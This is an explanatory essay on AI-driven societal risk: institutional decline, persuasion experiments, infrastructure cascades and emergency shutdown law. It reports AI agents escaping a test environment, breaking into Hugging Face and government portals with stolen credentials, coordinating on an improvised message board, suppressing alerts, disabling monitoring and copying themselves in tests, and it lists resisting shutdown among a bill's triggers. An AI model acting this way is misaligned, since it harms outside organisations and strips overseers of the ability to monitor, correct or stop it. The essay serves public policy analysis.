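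Perlman's reply is more convincing as an argument that AI need not make institutions decline than as reassurance that they won't. AI makes writing easier, which helps the tenant but also overloads the tribunal. The tribunal can cope only if its capacity grows as fast as the number of appeals, and public bodies usually adopt new technology more slowly than the people who write to them.

Paul Horwitz, who reviewed both articles for Jotwell, a journal where law professors recommend one another's work, thinks the two sides also differ over how to handle risk. Perlman wants to weigh costs and benefits for each use of AI. Hartzog and Silbey can be read as calling for precaution, because a society may be unable to rebuild institutions it has lost. Precaution makes most sense where a mistake is hard to undo, such as dismissing the last people who can do a job, but it is a poor reason to keep a tenant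 from using a chatbot.

### Many small harms and then a shock

Each of these mechanisms damages one institution at a time. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) explains how the damage could add up to a collapse. Under its "accumulative" hypothesis, a series of smaller disruptions gradually weakens a society until a triggering event causes an irreversible collapse. The paper contrasts this with the "decisive" hypothesis, in which a single abrupt event, such as the actions of a misaligned superintelligence, causes a previously healthy society to collapse.

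The two hypotheses differ in how harm spreads as well as in speed. In the decisive case, one very capable system gains influence over most of the economy and uses each gain to make the next, so nothing counteracts it. In the accumulative case, many ordinary systems each cause a problem in one area that might have been manageable alone, but the problems make one another worse. For example, people who lose their jobs to automation become angrier and easier to mislead, which makes it harder for a government to agree on help for the unemployed.

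The accumulative view also differs from gradual disempowerment, which can happen without a shock. In the accumulative view, people could still have a lot of formal power when the crisis arrives, but the institutions they need to exercise it no longer work.

Kasirzadeh illustrates her hypothesis with a scenario set in 2040. Fake media have made public debate nearly impossible, surveillance has destroyed trust in governments, automation has eliminated almost 40 percent of the jobs that existed before 2025, and insecure household devices give attackers a way in. Then an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents. Markets crash and people riot. Because the public no longer believes official announcements, governments cannot restore order or cooperate with one another, and regional conflicts grow into wars.

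This scenario's trigger is too large to show how much the earlier damage mattered, because simultaneous blackouts on three continents would be a disaster even for a society with excellent institutions. A better illustration would be a shock that societies have survived before, such as a contested election. Many countries have had one, and most settled it through recounts and courts. If the public no longer trusted any recording of the count, and the courts could not hear the complaints before the new government took office, the same dispute could end in violence.

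Critics might object that past civilizations collapsed without ending humanity's prospects. Kasirzadeh replies that today's world is far more interconnected, and points to how COVID-19 spread from one region to disrupt economies everywhere. But most of those economies recovered within a few years, which makes her claim that a collapse would be permanent the least certain part of the hypothesis. The rest would still matter without that claim, since a collapse that lasted a generation would be bad enough.

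Critics might also say that nobody can track so many interacting harms. She replies that this is a reason to build better monitoring, with separate bodies watching different sectors and sharing what they find, much as financial regulators watch for risks to the whole banking system. She doesn't say how to set thresholds, and without them a warning would be hard to act on.

### What persuasion experiments add

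If AI could change people's political views at will, it could damage elections and public debate faster than any of the other mechanisms. Two large experiments from 2026 seem to have conflicting results on whether it can.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, people in Britain rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI system or a human persuader, and then rated their agreement again. Conversations in the first experiment typically lasted 14 minutes. The researchers compared the change in agreement with that of people who had chatted about a neutral topic. The human persuaders included the winners of a three-week persuasion tournament, professional fundraisers with a median of about 10,000 career conversations,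 and debaters who had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition. The top performers could win £1,000.

| Human persuaders | Points by which they moved opinion | Points by which AI beat them |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Tournament winners | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional fundraisers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

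The coached debaters had spent about eight hours studying the AI that beat them, including what it would have said at any point in their own conversations. They caught up only when the researchers limited the AI to messages as short and slow as a person's. The limit cut the AI's checkable claims from about 37 per conversation to about 12. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally persuasive, and people mostly could not tell which persuaders had misled them.

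In the fourth experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Talking to a professional fundraiser raised the average gift by about 7 pence, and talking to AI raised it by about 21 pence. When the researchers surveyed people from the first three experiments again five to ten months later, AI's effect on their opinions had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable.

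Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, studied people using a chatbot for their own purposes. They built the chatbot, gave 3,160 American voters four weeks to get used to it, and then randomly divided them into three groups. For eight weeks, one group's chatbot quietly argued against the user's view on universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. The other two groups used an ordinary chatbot, and at the end one of them had a single conversation in which a chatbot openly tried to change their minds.

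The eight weeks of covert persuasion moved support for a payment of $1,500 a month by about 1 percentage point, which is too small to distinguish from zero. On a more sensitive index of three questions, the effect was detectable but tiny, at 0.034 standard deviations. The one open conversation moved support by 21 points and the index by 0.36 standard deviations.

Covert persuasion had little effect partly because the chatbot seldom had a chance to persuade. It brought up basic income in only 3.4 percent of conversations, and 40 percent of users never encountered the subject, even after the researchers added economic news to the home page. Rarity explains only part of the gap, because even among people who did receive the argument, the estimated effect was about 0.07 standard deviations, a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. A passing remark in a chat about household bills is much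 weaker than a sustained argument, and people who got more of these remarks were no more persuaded. Users also rated the covert chatbot as more biased and were less willing to keep using it.

Hackenburg and colleagues measured how persuasive AI is when people knowingly argue with it, while Velez and colleagues also tested covert persuasion. Velez and colleagues found a large effect in open conversation too, but their covert result is more reassuring for an election because most voters don't discuss politics with chatbots. In late September 2026, weeks before the midterms, only about 0.5 percent of US conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude concerned elections or voting.

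Officials, unlike voters, have to read arguments as part of their job. A planning officer has to consider the developer's case, and a regulator has to answer the company's lawyers. The effect fades within months, but that is little help if the official signs the permit the next morning. The larger effects in both experiments may therefore be more relevant to agencies and courts than to the electorate. This is an inference, because neither team tested officials, who have training and usually hear from both sides. Much of the advantage may cancel out if both sides use equally good AI, but it may not if only one can afford the best system.

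Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, argues that there is still no evidence of AI systems' persuasive power in the real world, even though every campaign and intelligence agency can now use them. This counts against the idea that AI is already swinging elections. It is weaker evidence about private lobbying, because outsiders rarely see the arguments and would struggle to tell why an official changed her mind.

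### Separating AI's effect from older decline

Opinion polls cannot show that AI is destroying institutions, because public trust in many of them was falling long before. In 2020, two years before the release of ChatGPT, the opinion editor of *The New York Times* lost his job after reporters from the separate news department protested. Horwitz saw this as a sign that people no longer respected the roles on which the newspaper depended. He suspects that AI is speeding up a decline that had already begun.

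A better test would compare similar offices that differ only in their use of AI. Suppose a benefits agency has 100 offices and chooses 50 by lottery to receive an AI system. At the start, judges overturn 10 percent of appealed decisions from both groups. Two years later, they overturn 16 percent from the offices with AI and 13 percent from the others. Three points of the rise occurred in both groups, so they have some other cause, such as budget cuts or a new law. The other three points are the effect of AI. The lottery matters because offices already in trouble might otherwise adopt AI first, and their existing problems would look like effects of AI.

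The agency should also switch the system off for an occasional day and count how many cases the staff can still decide and explain. The Polish researchers did something similar when they looked at examinations done without AI, though their result would have been much stronger with a comparison group of doctors who had never used the system.

A lottery among offices would miss harms that reach all of them at once, such as a flood of machine-written appeals. To detect such harms, researchers could compare institutions that accept free online filings with those that charge a fee or require people to appear in person, using records that begin well before 2022. If backlogs grew only where people could file online for free, and the extra filings were mostly machine-written, AI would be the likely cause. If backlogs grew equally everywhere, older problems such as staff shortages would be a better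 explanation.

Testing Kasirzadeh's hypothesis also requires measuring how long an institution takes to recover from a small shock. Researchers who study ecosystems treat slower recovery as a sign that a system may be close to a tipping point. At 9,900 appeals a year, the imaginary tribunal would pass every ordinary inspection, but it would take two years to clear 200 extra cases from a local storm, when it once took less than three months.

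## The view that collapse comes as a sudden failure of infrastructure

Under Kasirzadeh's accumulative hypothesis, collapse requires years of decay before the final shock. Others fear that a large enough shock could ruin even a healthy society, because a country with good courts and honest elections still needs electricity, telephones and running water, and could lose them all in a day. Kuang's *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* (2026) reports that California's governor, Gavin Newsom, ordered new AI safety proposals in September 2026 partly in response to public alarm that AI might bring down the power grid.

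### Attacks, runaway agents and shared faults

People could use AI to attack infrastructure. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it linked to the Chinese state had used Anthropic's model Claude to try to break into about 30 organizations, and that AI did 80 to 90 percent of the work. The group got into only a few of them, and it wanted to steal information rather than cause damage. Power companies also usually keep grid controls on a separate network that is harder to reach than their office computers. But AI lets a small group attack many more targets at once than it could without it.

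AI agents could also cause a failure that nobody ordered. An agent with a narrow goal might break into a system to get something it needs and damage the system in the process.

Many systems could also fail together because they share a model or a supplier. Suppose half of a country's hospitals, banks and power companies run their agents on the same model, and an update makes it misread dates. They would all have trouble on the same morning, and switching to a backup supplier wouldn't help a hospital if the backup used the same model.

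The cause of an infrastructure failure affects what officials can do about it. After a repair, an attacker can return by another route, and a capable AI agent might too, whereas a faulty update stays fixed. Switching AI off could stop an agent and might slow an attacker, but it would help little if the failure happened because AI systems stopped working. Officials may not know the cause in the first hours, and RAND has built a crisis exercise around this problem.

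### How one failure causes others

A cascading failure spreads from one service to others that depend on it. It can also happen inside a single power grid. When a line fails, its current moves to neighboring lines, which may then overload and disconnect. In August 2003 this process cut power to about 50 million people in the United States and Canada. It began when a few lines in Ohio sagged into trees. A software fault had silenced the alarms, so the operators didn't realize for more than an hour that their grid was in trouble.

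Failures also spread between services, usually with a delay. Mobile phone masts often have batteries that last a few hours. Card terminals and cash machines need electricity and a data connection, so most payments stop early. Water can flow from towers for perhaps a day after the pumps stop. Hospitals have generators, and US hospitals plan for up to 96 hours without outside supplies, but they also need water, and nurses who can buy gasoline to get to work.

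Some services depend on each other, which makes them hard to restart. Grid operators need telephones to coordinate a restart, and the telephone network needs power. In Texas in February 2021, emergency power cuts stopped equipment that supplied natural gas to power plants, which left the plants with even less fuel.

### A simple model of cascades

Suppose each failure causes *R* others on average. One initial failure then causes *R* more, those cause *R*² more, and so on. If *R* is below 1, the expected total is

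1 + *R* + *R*² + *R*³ + … = 1/(1 − *R*).

When *R* is 0.5, the total is 2, so the average failure brings down one other service. When *R* is 0.9, the total is 10, and when it is 0.99, the total is 100. The total has no finite limit once *R* reaches 1. Small changes in *R* therefore matter most when it is close to 1. Lowering *R* from 0.9 to 0.8 halves the expected damage, while lowering it from 0.5 to 0.4 reduces the damage by only a sixth.

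Even when *R* is above 1, most cascades may stop by chance. If *R* is 1.1 and the number of further failures each failure causes follows a Poisson distribution, the usual formula for independent random events, about 82 percent of cascades die out. The rest keep growing as long as there is something left to fail.

In reality the number of failures is limited, because a service that is already down cannot fail again. The model also treats all services alike, but a broken payment app may affect nothing else, while a power failure affects nearly everything. Finally, the model starts with a single failure, whereas a shared fault can stop many services at once. If it stops 1,000 hospitals, an *R* of only 0.5 gives an expected total of 2,000 failures, so a shared supplier can cause great damage even where failures hardly spread.

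The most serious omission is how long a failure lasts. A two-hour power cut causes few other failures, because batteries and water towers last longer than that. After five days, many hospitals have run out of fuel. *R* might be 0.2 if engineers restore power by the evening, 0.9 if they need four days, and above 1 if they need two weeks. These figures are invented, but they show why the speed of repair can decide whether a failure spreads. Engineers have fitted models of this kind to records of failed power lines, but nobody has a reliable estimate of *R* for a whole economy.

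### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped a test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. OpenAI was measuring how well the models could find and exploit security flaws, so it had reduced the safeguards that normally make them refuse such work. The test environment had no direct internet connection, but the models got out through a previously unknown flaw, according to a July 21 statement by OpenAI (2026). They inferred that Hugging Face might have the solutions to the test and broke in to get them, partly with stolen credentials.

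Many copies of the models worked together on the attack. According to Mission Local, about 1,200 agents found a message board that agents had improvised inside OpenAI's network, and 700 of them joined in. The attack lasted from July 9 to July 13 and involved roughly 17,600 actions, according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*.

The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, took full control of at least one machine and downloaded four private code repositories, as Axios reported in *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). They also read some internal data. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports no sign of tampering with its public models and datasets.

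Hugging Face noticed the attack because it uses language models to sort through security alerts, and several alerts together pointed to an intruder. Its staff cut off the agents' network access, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the stolen credentials. They stopped the attack without knowing whose models were involved, and nobody had to find the data center and shut it down. KQED reports that Hugging Face had stopped the intrusion days before it heard from OpenAI. OpenAI's security team had meanwhile found the activity independently. It learned that its models were responsible when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials and heard that this had already happened, as Willison points out in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026).

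OpenAI could have stepped in sooner. Axios reports that an internal team saw an agent using the message board in May, and that a monitoring tool raised an alarm on June 27, but the staff on call decided the test could continue. The agents also got into OpenAI's own systems, where they could read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for a security monitoring tool. They gained full control of one OpenAI machine on July 19, three days after Hugging Face disclosed the attack.

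OpenAI deactivated and encrypted the research prototype that had done most of the hacking, and paused some of its other work on models. In August it called the incident a "warning shot", according to Newsweek's *Gavin Newsom wants California to have power to shut down "rogue" AI* (2026). Alabama's attorney general sent a subpoena that month, after several states jointly wrote to the company to demand an explanation, according to the office's announcement, *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026). A California state emergency official told a hearing that the hack "did not meet the threshold" at which the state's AI safety law requires developers to report an incident.

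California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on November 16. He alleges that the company misled the public about its safety and knowingly developed dangerous models without adequate safeguards, which would make it a "public nuisance" under state law. He wants a judge to order changes and make OpenAI give up any profits from the practices he objects to. OpenAI replied that the lawsuit singles it out for a problem every major AI company has found (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). Bonta's office calls the Hugging Face hack "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). The alarm on June 27 is better evidence for that than anything about the models.

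### Later incidents

When Newsom published recommendations for an emergency shutdown power on November 18, his office cited "dozens of recent incidents" in which models had escaped tests and exploited flaws on outside platforms. The announcement, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026), doesn't list the incidents, but several are public.

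In the weeks after the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic and Meta said that their models had also hacked real systems during tests. On August 5, the UK's AI Security Institute described an agent that had faked identities to plant malicious software, and OpenAI disclosed that another agent had broken into a real website (Constantin, *More AI agents escaped their tests, OpenAI and UK reveal*, 2026).

In September the Australian government revealed that OpenAI agents had broken into a data portal of Medicare, the public health insurer, in June. The agents did not reach anyone's medical records. The government did not learn of the breach for almost three months. OpenAI apologized for the delay (Smalley and Greig, 2026, *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization*). A few days later it disclosed a break-in at another Australian agency (ABC News, 2026,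 *OpenAI reveals another hack into a government agency in Australia*). Its agents had also posted 53 images from ChatGPT users online and tried to hack US government sites.

*Top AI companies probing tens of thousands of security incidents* (Mills, 2026) reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were reviewing far more cases. That figure is less alarming than it sounds because it includes failed attempts and tests in which researchers were trying to make a model misbehave, and most of the cases are not known to have harmed anyone. The companies also carry out hundreds of thousands of test runs, and problems in 5 percent of 400,000 runs would amount to 20,000 incidents. Still, OpenAI took the matter seriously enough to pause training of its most capable models. In October it reported that agents it used internally had suppressed alerts and turned off monitoring, which Bonta cites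 in his lawsuit.

None of these incidents is known to have interrupted an essential service. Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (2026) says that agents have also attacked banks, but doesn't name any. The agents at Hugging Face were trying to get test answers from a database, so they had no reason to stop the servers, but a saboteur with the same abilities would have a reason. The incidents are therefore good evidence that AI can get into well-defended systems without human direction, but weaker evidence that an agent would cause a blackout by itself.

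The target also benefited from being a technology company whose own AI and security specialists could work around the clock, whereas a small town's water company has no AI or security specialists.

### The outages of November 2026

A week of failures in November 2026 made many people wonder whether something larger was under way. The Associated Press report *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026) lists the failures.

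| Date | Organization | Effect | Stated cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 11 | Microsoft | Email and other office software failed worldwide | A server upgrade, and a hidden defect in a network fix begun in the summer |
| November 13 | Federal Aviation Administration | Flights stayed on the ground nationwide for over four hours, the longest such stop in 25 years | A fault in the agency's network |
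| November 16 | JPMorgan Chase | Payments arrived late | A software bug |
| November 16 | United Airlines | Departing flights left late | A system outage |
| November 17 | Apple | The App Store and other services went down | An internal update |
| November 17 | Marriott | Customers had trouble signing in | A technical issue |
| November 17 | National Security Agency | An internal network for classified messages went down | Routine maintenance |

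The government and the companies said they had no evidence of a cyberattack or of any link between the outages, and Microsoft said AI agents had not caused its failure. Hackers breached an unclassified CIA system at around the same time, but that was a separate event, and it was unclear who was behind it. Increased attention may explain part of the apparent cluster. After two stories made headlines worldwide in three days, even a sign-in problem at a hotel chain became national news.

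AI played an indirect part in at least one case. In October it helped researchers find serious flaws in PHP, a programming language used by a large share of the world's websites, and organizations hurried to install the fixes. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said that some systems did "not come back up" after this patching, and that this was what had happened at the National Security Agency.

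Delaying patches is also risky. Google reported the same month that attackers were using AI to study security patches, identify the flaws they repair, and exploit those flaws on machines that still lack the fix. An organization that spends three weeks testing a patch is exposed throughout that time, but installing it overnight may break the organization's own systems. If AI keeps finding flaws at this rate, disruption from hurried repairs could become common even without any attack.

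The public's reaction could add to the harm. Mathis noted in *Are AI-driven outages the new normal?* (2026) that the outages set off panic buying. This can leave shops short of goods even when their suppliers are working normally.

### The CrowdStrike outage of 2024

The most costly failure of a shared supplier so far happened on July 19, 2024, when the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update to software that runs deep inside the Windows operating system. The failure did not involve AI agents. Microsoft estimated that the update crashed 8.5 million computers. Airlines canceled thousands of flights, hospitals postponed operations, and some American emergency call centers lost their systems.

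CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but computers that had already crashed could not download the correction. Somebody had to restart most of them by hand and delete a file. The company said 97 percent were working again six days later. Most airlines recovered within a couple of days, but Delta canceled about 7,000 flights over five days because its software for assigning crews couldn't catch up with the changes.

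In the branching model, this outage had a very large number of initial failures and a low *R*. The insurance firm Parametrix estimated that the outage cost the largest American companies $5.4 billion, about one two-thousandth of Bostrom and Cirkovic's threshold for a global catastrophe.

A shared AI model could fail in a similar way. If customers reach the model over the internet, its developer can restore the previous version centrally, which would be easier than visiting millions of machines. Repair would be harder if the faulty model had been making decisions for weeks before anyone noticed, because restoring the old version would not undo wrong prescriptions or payments.

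### From outage to collapse

None of the outages above came close to a collapse in Steel and colleagues' sense, because people could restore the services. To cause one, a failure would have to outlast the supplies that people and repair crews depend on. In most places, hospital fuel and food in shops would run short within days. After two or three weeks of a nationwide power cut, repair crews might lack fuel, food and working telephones, and repairs could stall. This is a rough estimate, since no modern country has gone through such an outage.

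Even much longer outages don't necessarily lead to collapse. After Hurricane Maria struck Puerto Rico in September 2017, some residents waited about eleven months for electricity, and researchers attributed thousands of deaths to the storm and its aftermath. But the island kept its government and courts. The mainland sent crews, equipment and money, and residents could move there. If infrastructure failed in every region at once, no region could send such help.

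Disruptions from past cyberattacks were short partly because people could work without the computers. In December 2015, hackers cut off electricity to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine. Staff drove to the substations and closed the switches by hand, and everyone had power again within about six hours.

Luck has also helped. In 2017 malicious software aimed at Ukraine spread around the world and wiped the network of the shipping company Maersk, including all but one copy of the records that controlled who could log in. The surviving copy was in Ghana, where a power cut had taken the office offline before the attack. Maersk reinstalled about 45,000 computers in ten days, but recovery would have taken far longer without that copy.

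An attacker who wanted a lasting failure would therefore target equipment that takes a long time to replace. In 2007, engineers at the Idaho National Laboratory wrecked a large diesel generator by sending commands to its controls, which showed that software can do physical damage. Large transformers are a greater worry because replacing one can take two years or more. But grids have protective devices that disconnect equipment before it burns out, and utilities keep some spares. To cause a shortage, the attacker would have to defeat those devices at many sites that do not all use the same technology. AI could reduce the effort required, but no incident so far has shown it doing so.

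How quickly the next large outage ends will also depend on how AI changes repair. If utilities dismiss the staff who can work a substation by hand, a failure like the one in Ukraine could last days instead of hours. But AI can also make diagnosis much faster. Hugging Face used it to reconstruct what the intruding agents had done from a log of more than 17,000 events, in hours rather than the usual days. The commercial models it tried first refused because their safeguards could not distinguish a defender from an attacker, so the company ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own machines. Hugging Face now advises others to have such a model ready before an attack.

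## The case for a power to shut AI systems down in an emergency

Hugging Face stopped its intruders without help from any government. Supporters of a shutdown power worry about victims that could not do the same, such as a small water company, and about developers that cannot or will not switch off their own models. No US federal law gives officials a power designed for that situation. Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat from California, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican from Texas, introduced a bill to create one on July 23, 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack.

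### Why supporters want the power in advance

Supporters of a shutdown power argue first that it could work faster than the courts. The attack on Hugging Face lasted four days, and California sued OpenAI four months later. A judge can issue a temporary order within hours, but only after someone brings a claim against a particular company and shows some evidence, and Hugging Face did not know whose models were attacking it. An agency could act sooner if developers had to report problems to it and it could order a shutdown on its own authority.

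Supporters also doubt that developers will always stop a system themselves. Suppose a company notices odd behavior in a model that earns it $30 million a day. Suspending the model for five days would cost the company $150 million and its customers another $200 million. The company's staff see a 5 percent chance that the behavior leads to a $10 billion disaster, so the expected damage from keeping the model running is $500 million, more than the $350 million total cost of suspending it. But the company may expect to pay only a fifth of any damage, because victims would struggle to prove the cause. Keeping the model running would then cost the company $100 million on average, less than the $150 million it would lose by suspending it. An official who weighs everyone's losses would suspend the model.

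A company might also want to stop a system and find that it can't. In *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch*, a 2026 press release from Rep. Ted Lieu's office, Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI says that no law guarantees that developers can shut down a system that malfunctions or escapes their control. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stricter AI rules, adds that models in controlled tests have tried to disable their own oversight and copy themselves to outside servers.

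The last part of the argument is that officials need the power before an emergency begins. Lieu (2026) wrote in *AI is already too powerful* that "emergencies are the wrong time to invent procedure." His example is the export controls that the Commerce Department placed on Anthropic's models Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 12. Researchers at Amazon had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards that let people use it to find and exploit security flaws. The department barred only foreign nationals from using the models. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). The department lifted the controls later that month.

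Although the models did go offline, this episode does not prove that Washington already has the tools it needs. They went offline for everyone only because Anthropic had no way to separate American users from the rest. If it had, the same rule would have left the models running for Americans. An export control also provides no milder option, such as slowing a model down or disabling one of its abilities.

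Lieu compares his proposal to the government's power to recall food and cars. Congress let the Food and Drug Administration order food recalls in 2011, but the agency issued its first order only in 2018, because companies nearly always withdrew products when it asked them to. A shutdown power might likewise serve mainly to make it harder for companies to refuse when the government asks them to shut a system down.

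Lieu also cites a poll by the AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group, in which 86 percent of voters wanted companies to keep the ability to shut their systems down. The poll is weaker support for the bill than it seems, because requiring a company to have an off switch is less controversial than letting an official use it.

### What the AI Kill Switch Act covers

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), H.R. 9917, would give the new power to the Department of Homeland Security, acting through its cybersecurity agency. The bill applies to AI systems developed with more than $100 million of computing power at US cloud prices. If renting a chip costs $2 an hour, that is 50 million chip-hours. The imaginary model with 100 billion weights described earlier needed about 4.2 million chip-hours, or $8 million, so the bill would not cover it. As chips improve, $100 million will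 buy more computing, and more capable models will fall below the threshold unless the department changes it. The bill requires the department to update the definitions within 90 days and every year after.

The law also applies only if a company offers the system to others, for example through a website, and earned at least $500 million from "such technology" in the previous calendar year. A start-up that released a very capable model in March 2027 would not be covered until January 2028 at the earliest. If "such technology" means one system, rather than all of a company's large systems, even OpenAI's newest model might be exempt in its first year. The department could probably close this gap when it updates the definitions. Systems that a company offers only for personal, academic or noncommercial use are exempt.

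The department could issue an order only after one of four kinds of incident. The examples below are imaginary.

| Incident | Example |
|---|---|
| The system interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down | An agent moves its work to another server when staff try to stop it |
| The system does something its developer or operator did not intend, which kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in damage | An agent that dispatches ambulances leaves some of them waiting, and 12 patients die |
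| The system conceals an ability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism | A model deletes the log entries that would show what it did |
| Loss of control: the system pursues a goal its developer or operator did not intend | An agent told to cut a power company's costs loosens the grid's safety limits without permission |

Only the ambulance case requires any damage, and its $100 million threshold is one-fourteenth of the amount at which bounded loss of control begins for Stix and colleagues. Officials could therefore step in long before a catastrophe. But they would first have to determine that an incident "has occurred", so they could not act against a model that seemed dangerous but had not yet done any of these four things. Lieu's article describes a broader power than the bill does, one that covers models that pose a catastrophic risk.

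### Orders, appeals and penalties

After consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, the Secretary of Homeland Security could order the company to block certain accounts, end all user access, stop running the model or shut it down completely. The action would have to be proportionate to the incident. When writing the rules on what companies must be able to do, the department would also have to consider milder steps, such as slowing the model down, disabling one of its abilities or moving customers to an earlier version, and whether each step could disrupt critical infrastructure.

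A company that receives an order must carry it out "as soon as practicable", keep the model weights and records for investigators to study, warn users, and confirm that it has complied. The department then checks that the company has complied, inspecting the site if necessary, and reports to Congress.

The company has 48 hours to ask the department to reconsider, but the order stays in force meanwhile. The department has five days to answer, and if it doesn't, the request fails. The company can also go to the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days. Unless a court steps in, its model could be offline for up to a week before the department answers a request. Supporters accept this because an order that a company could suspend by appealing would be useless against harm that spreads in hours. The bill sets no expiry date for an order, which matters to anyone who fears that officials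 would misuse the power.

Defying an emergency order could cost a company up to $20 million a day, and other violations up to $2 million a day. A company with revenue of $500 million a year takes in about $1.4 million a day, so the larger fine would soon ruin it. A company with revenue of $50 billion a year takes in about $137 million a day and could afford to pay for some time. The department can impose a fine only after a hearing, but it can also ask the Attorney General to take the company to court.

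### Whether the bill would reach the likeliest emergencies

The main objection to the bill is that it might not have applied to either of the events its sponsors cite. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes that an incident counts only if it happens "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing", and that the Hugging Face attack began inside a test and involved a model OpenAI had not released. A government lawyer could reasonably argue that the bill defines red-teaming as testing "in a controlled environment", which the agents had left by the time they reached Hugging Face, but a company could contest that reading in the middle of an emergency. The June case fits even less well, because researchers had found a way around a model's safeguards, but the model had not hidden anything, resisted an instruction or caused the damage the bill requires.

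Congress could fix the testing exemption by adding a sentence that covers any system that gets out of its test environment. Open-weight models are harder to address because their developers cannot recall them. Lieu told CNBC that the bill as written would not affect them, according to *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year* (2026), also from the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu. He still argued for acting now because, he said, the most advanced closed models, which run on their developers' own systems, are already hacking other companies. That justifies starting with closed models, although an attacker who feared a shutdown could still choose an open one.

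At the end of November the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu wants Congress to pass it before the session ends in early January. If that fails, he can reintroduce it in the next Congress, when Democrats will control the House and he will be their fourth-ranking leader.

Other federal proposals overlap with Lieu's. In September, Senate negotiators were working on a draft that would override state AI laws and let the government block unsafe models, as Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. On November 19, three House members released an outline of a SAFE AI Act, which the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs announced in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). The outline includes an emergency power to stop models that pose a "serious and immediate danger". Bureau of AI objects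 in *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers* (2026) that this phrase requires a judgment but gives no measure of what would count. An official with such a power could act before any damage occurred, which Lieu's bill often would not allow, but could also more easily act on a mistaken fear.

### California's recommendations

In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required large developers to be able to shut their AI models down fully, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. He objected that the bill covered models based on their size and cost, when smaller ones might be just as dangerous, and that it could give the public a false sense of security. He then asked a group of experts for advice. Their report recommended protecting whistleblowers but did not mention a kill switch, according to TechRepublic's *California Needs AI Law to Protect from 'Irreversible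 Harms,' Experts Say*.

The incidents of 2026 revived the idea of an emergency shutdown power. On September 18 Newsom signed *Executive Order N-9-26* (State of California, 2026), which asked state agencies whether California could require a kill switch for frontier models and have independent organizations regularly check that it works. The agencies, advised by four outside experts, published their recommendations on November 18. They recommended that developers be required to write plans for shutting their models down, have outsiders verify the plans and demonstrate that they can carry them out. The state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. Lost Coast Outpost reports that the state could use this power when a company refuses to contain its system, whereas Lieu's bill does not require officials to let the company try first.

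The recommendations would also require companies to report a critical safety incident within 48 hours, instead of the 15 days that state law now allows and Lieu's bill would allow. In the case of the Hugging Face attack, a report 48 hours after OpenAI's monitoring alarm of June 27 would have arrived ten days before the attack began, while a report after 15 days would have arrived on July 12, when the attack was almost over. But a shorter deadline helps only if the law treats such an alarm as an incident, and a state official has said that even the attack fell short of the present threshold. The recommendations would therefore widen the definition too.

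The most far-reaching proposal would let the state cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs its own successor without human input. The Governor of California warns that people could otherwise lose track of how the technology is developing and lose control of it. Developers would have to disclose how much computing power they use to automate AI research. The cap would be preventive, and it would matter most if new models were running before officials had finished studying the previous ones. The rule would be hard to write because engineers already use AI for much of their ordinary programming. A limit on computing power is easier to check than a rule about "human input", but a company could stay within the limit by finding methods that need less computing.

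The main objection to the plan is that one state would be making decisions for the rest of the country. A shutdown order from Sacramento could cut off an AI system used by a hospital in Ohio, whose voters have no say in California. The state's reply is that Congress has not acted and that California has 32 of the top 50 private AI companies, by the executive order's count. An order addressed to a company in San Francisco could stop a model even if the servers were in Texas. Courts might still find that such an order interferes too much with trade between states.

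Congress could also prevent California from deciding the matter. The original version of the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill on frontier AI, would have barred states from adding "new substantive obligations" on developers in areas such as audits and incident reporting. Under a revised summary from November 19, the bill would instead keep state laws that protect people better than the federal rules, Broadband Breakfast reports, but the sponsors had not released the new text by the end of the month.

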